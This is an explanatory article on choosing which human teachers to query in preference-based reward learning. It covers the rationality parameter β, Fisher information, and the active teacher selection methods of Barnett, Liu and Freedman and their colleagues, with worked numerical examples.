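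Suppose the algorithm assigns a 50% probability to A's reward exceeding B's by 0.5 and a 50% probability to it exceeding B's by 2. A perfect teacher chooses A in either case, so her answer adds no information. A teacher with β = 1 chooses B 38% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 12% of the time if it is 2. If she chooses B, the probability of the smaller gap rises from 50% to 76%. Averaged over her possible answers, the variance of the algorithm's estimate of the gap falls from 0.56 to 0.51.

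Now suppose the algorithm assigns equal probability to gaps of 1 and −1, so either item could be better. One answer from the perfect teacher shows which item is better and reduces the variance from 1 to 0. An answer from the teacher with β = 1 reduces it only to 0.79. Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern with normally distributed beliefs. A high β was best when the belief was broad or didn't favour either item, and a lower β was best when the belief was narrow and already favoured one of them.

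The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity, explains both results. For one answer from a teacher who is right with probability p, the information about the reward gap is

β² · p(1 − p)

Raising β increases the first factor, because the teacher's choice rate responds more strongly to the gap. But it decreases the second factor, because a teacher who is almost always right gives the same answer over a wide range of gaps.

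| β | Right answers, gap of 1 | Information, gap of 1 | Information, gap of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 19.7 |

With a gap of 1, the teacher with β = 2 is the most informative of the four. The teacher with β = 10 errs only about once in 22,000 answers at that gap, so her answers show the order of the items but almost nothing about the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.1, she is by far the most informative. An answer gives the most information about a given gap when β times the gap is about 2.4, where the teacher is right about 92% of the time.

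This reconciles Barnett and colleagues' result with the 2022 experiment. None of the four specialists had a β above 1, so the most expert teacher was also the most informative on any pair with a gap below 2.4. The alternative was usually a teacher who was close to guessing, and whose mistakes provide almost no information about gaps of that size.

Barnett and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness and was either vegan-friendly or not. The algorithm could choose from 21 teachers, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. In 100 runs, each with its own set of true weights and 100 queries, choosing teachers with the algorithm gave more accurate estimates of the weights than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking the one with β = 1, or asking a random one. The algorithm tended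 to start with high-β teachers, whose answers show which restaurant is better, and move to lower-β teachers to learn by how much.

However, the less rational teachers in this simulation were still very accurate. The true weights ranged from −10 to 10, so the reward gap has a standard deviation of about 30. On a pair with a gap of 30, even the teacher with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. The experiment therefore supports choosing a very accurate teacher over a practically infallible one, but not choosing one who is often wrong.

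Human labellers are probably well short of the point at which more expertise becomes a disadvantage. Agreement rates of 63% to 77% in the early language-model projects suggest that most teachers are right less than 92% of the time on typical queries, so a better teacher would usually be more informative.

### Choosing the teacher and the query together

Barnett and colleagues drew their pairs at random. If the algorithm can choose the pairs, it can get more information from an expert by asking her to compare items with closer rewards. As the gap between the two rewards approaches zero, the information approaches β²/4, which increases with β. Suppose an expert who makes no mistakes ranks A above an item known to be worth 2 and below an item known to be worth 3. Her answers place A's reward between 2 and 3. This works only if the algorithm has suitable items to compare with A, and some of their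 rewards are already known.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the teacher and the query together. They give each teacher a separate β for each category of prompt, such as law or music, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Use the current reward estimate to calculate how much every available combination of teacher and query would add to what the data so far reveal.
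2. Choose the combination that adds the most.
3. Ask that teacher that query.
4. Refit the reward to all the answers, with each teacher's β in the choice model.

To measure what the data reveal, they use the determinant of the information matrix H, which records how precisely the answers determine each feature weight and combination of weights. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. If z is the difference in features between the two responses, the best combination is the one with the highest value of

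β² · p(1 − p) · (zᵀH⁻¹z)

The last factor is large when the responses differ in ways about which earlier answers give little information. It doesn't depend on the teacher, so the choice of teacher for a given query depends only on β²·p(1 − p). Liu and colleagues prove that, as a result, the most rational teacher is not always the most informative. They also prove that, with enough answers, choosing the teacher and query together gives a determinant at least as large as choosing only one of them.

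They conclude that questions about law shouldn't go only to lawyers. This goes well beyond the theorem, which shows only that a less rational teacher *can* be more informative. For that to apply here, the lawyers would have to pick the better option so reliably that their answers no longer showed how much better it was, and the algorithm would have to have no harder questions to ask them.

The theory assumes every β is known. For practical use, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating β from past preference data, as they did with PRISM, which records who gave each answer. They report that their method beat the alternatives in simulations and on several language-model datasets.

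### When mistakes are misleading

An algorithm can infer the size of a gap from a teacher's mistakes only if it knows her β, because any error in β rescales the inferred gap.

Her errors also have to follow the logistic formula. Suppose a teacher with β = 2 judges a pair with a gap of 5. Under the formula, she would choose the worse item about once in 22,000 answers. If she misclicks 5% of the time, the algorithm will infer a gap of ln(0.95/0.05)/2, or about 1.5. If her mistakes come from a preference for longer responses, they will reflect the difference in length rather than quality.

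The teachers must also share a reward. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that constant, known β values are a simplification, and leave systematic biases, specialisation and differences in taste to future work. Until an algorithm can estimate β reliably, it is safer to ask the more expert teacher, because the exact form of the errors matters less for inferring which item is better than for inferring how much better it is.

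### Deciding when to ask

Every query takes time and money. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) account for this in a decision problem called the Hidden Utility Bandit. It extends the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with uncertain payoffs.

In the Hidden Utility Bandit, each arm produces items at random, such as papers from a particular conference. Each item has a utility (reward), which the agent receives but can't see. At every step, the agent either pulls an arm and sees which item it gets, or asks a teacher to compare two random items. Each teacher has a known β and query cost. The agent tries to maximise its total utility minus query costs, with later steps counting for less.

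*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), the preprint of this work, uses a system that recommends conferences to a student to illustrate the problem. Papers about applications have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. ICLR publishes 80% applications and 20% theory, so its average relevance is 6.6. ICML publishes 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, so its average is 5.6. If applications were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML would be the better choice. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order either way, so the system has to learn how *much* better applications are.

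The teachers are three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the second professor may sometimes be more informative than the third, because how often she makes mistakes indicates the size of the gap in value between two options. That is true in principle, but with β = 0.01 she prefers applications to benchmarks 50.7% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.2% if it is 1. Telling these rates apart by two standard errors would take about 40,000 answers, but each simulation lasted only 1,000 steps.

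### How Active Teacher Selection works

Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), treats the unknown utilities and the contents of the arms as the hidden state of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and uses a planner called POMCPOW to choose each step:

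1. Sample a possible state from the current distribution.
2. Simulate a sequence of arm pulls and queries, updating the simulated beliefs after each observation.
3. At the end of the sequence, estimate the remaining value by assuming that the agent always pulls the arm that looks best at that point.
4. Repeat this many times and take the first step with the highest average value.

The planner will therefore ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve later choices by more than the penalty for asking. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm looks only one answer ahead and has no arms to pull, so it never has to decide whether to stop asking. With enough simulations per step, ATS approaches the best possible plan, but it has no guarantee of how close it gets with a limited number.

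Freedman and colleagues estimate the teachers' β values separately, rather than having ATS learn them during the task. They use the log-odds of each teacher's choices on the same pair, which gives the ratios described earlier. In a test with true values of 0.01 and 1, they rescaled the larger estimate to 1 and found a mean squared error of 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. They call this accurate, and it is good enough to tell a guesser from a competent teacher, but not to separate teachers with β values of 0.8 and 1. Adding β to the hidden state would let ATS learn it during the task, but would make the planning problem harder.

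### What Active Teacher Selection achieved

Freedman and colleagues ran ATS 25 times on each of 20 versions of the conference problem. They compared it with naive methods that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities, and then always recommended the conference that looked best. ATS earned the most discounted utility and learned the relevance scores most accurately, though the naive methods that explored longer found the best conference about as often.

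The naive methods estimated relevance from the professor with β = 0.01, whose answers are close to random. A naive method that used the professor with β = 50 would have been a harder test. ATS is better compared with a version that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time. That version recommended all the conferences about equally often and usually failed to find the best one. Choosing the professor was clearly valuable here, where two of the three were almost useless.

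When the researchers charged more for the professors' answers, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to identify the best conference and earned slightly less.

They also applied ATS to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines, in which the arms are two vaccines and no vaccine, and the "teachers" are three kinds of test. A patient with no symptoms has a utility of 8, one with a cough 3 and one with a fever 0.5. The preprint lists these values for the tests:

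| Test | β | Estimated price | Cost in the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 | 0.006 |
| Antigen | 1.32 | $42 | 0.21 |
| RT-PCR | 2.54 | $62 | 0.31 |

ATS needed far fewer tests than the naive methods to identify the better vaccine. But a method that pulled arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more utility than ATS. Freedman and colleagues reasonably argue that a trial should also find out which vaccine works, but the utility in the simulation doesn't include that goal.

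The simulated costs also make the choice between cheap and expensive tests less important than it looks. Each query uses up a step in which the agent could have pulled an arm and earned between 5.0 and 7.5 on average. That lost reward is at least 16 times the cost of the most expensive test. The tests are probably too accurate as well. With these utilities, an antigen test would confuse a healthy patient with a feverish one only once in 20,000 times. The trial is a useful demonstration of the method, but weak evidence about how to weigh a teacher's cost against her expertise.

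The information formula gives a rough guide to a fair price for an answer. On close calls, the information in an answer is proportional to β², so a teacher with twice the β is worth up to four times the price, and one answer from an expert with β = 3 is as informative as 36 answers from novices with β = 0.5. The expert's advantage is smaller on easier queries, and it can disappear if only the size of the gap between the options is unknown.

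ATS needs a list of possible utilities short enough that it can update its beliefs about them exactly. Using ATS with a neural reward model would require approximating those updates, which Freedman and colleagues describe as a significant engineering challenge.

### When a bad first impression lasts

An algorithm that chooses teachers by their estimated expertise also determines how much it will learn about each of them. Suppose one teacher is right 80% of the time and another 70%. The algorithm gives each five test questions and then always asks whoever has the better record. The weaker teacher has a 23% chance of scoring higher on the test.

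If each query goes to the teacher with the best record so far, a good teacher can be dropped because of a few early mistakes. When the better teacher answers only three of her first five queries correctly, her record is 60%. The weaker teacher then gets all the later queries, and her record settles near 70%. Unless it drops below 60% at some point, the better teacher is never asked again. Early good luck does less lasting damage, because an overrated teacher keeps getting queries until her record falls.

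Joint training can make this worse because the reward model learns mostly from the favoured teachers, and any mistake they share makes the excluded teacher's old answers look even less reliable. ATS, by contrast, never revises β, so a teacher whose β starts near zero keeps that estimate however good her answers are.

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, which could happen if the algorithm treats legitimate dissent as error. The algorithm could then ask some groups too rarely and lose their perspectives. The researchers suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and placing fairness constraints on who gets the queries.

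The usual remedy is to keep exploring by asking some teachers who don't currently look best, in case they have been underrated. Suppose a project has 10,000 queries and 40 teachers, and that the best teacher is right 85% of the time and the average teacher 70%. Sending 5% of the queries to random teachers instead of the best one gives each teacher 12 or 13 more answers and adds about 75 wrong answers to the dataset, less than 1% of the total.

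Exploration takes many more queries when expertise varies by domain. With ten domains, there are 400 combinations of teacher and domain, so the same 500 queries provide about one answer for each. Getting 12 or 13 answers for each would take 5,000 queries, half of the total. If the accuracies were the same, this would add about 750 wrong answers.

The algorithm can use fewer queries for exploration by exploring only when it has little evidence about a teacher. One common approach is to compare the upper ends of the teachers' confidence intervals. A record of three out of five has a 95% interval of about 23% to 88%, while 350 out of 500 has an interval of 66% to 74%. Since 88% is higher than 74%, the algorithm gives the first teacher another query. If she then reaches 60 out of 100, the upper end falls to 69%, and the algorithm has a much better reason to stop asking her.

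Asking several teachers the same query is another way to explore. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) studies an algorithm that keeps asking experts about a case until it is confident enough in the label. On one dataset, this reached 88% accuracy with an average of 6 experts per case, compared with 12 for a method that asked a fixed number. On another dataset, greedily choosing the experts who currently looked best did better than the other selection strategies. The paper attributes this to asking several experts in each round, which also collects answers from some who aren't top-ranked. A greedy algorithm that asks only one teacher per query doesn't get this benefit.

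Sending each query to a specialist makes the choice of teacher depend on the pair being compared, and pooling does the most harm in this case. It also removes the shared queries needed to compare teachers' β values. A developer who assigns queries this way should therefore include β in the choice model and reserve some of the exploration budget for queries that specialists from different domains can all judge.
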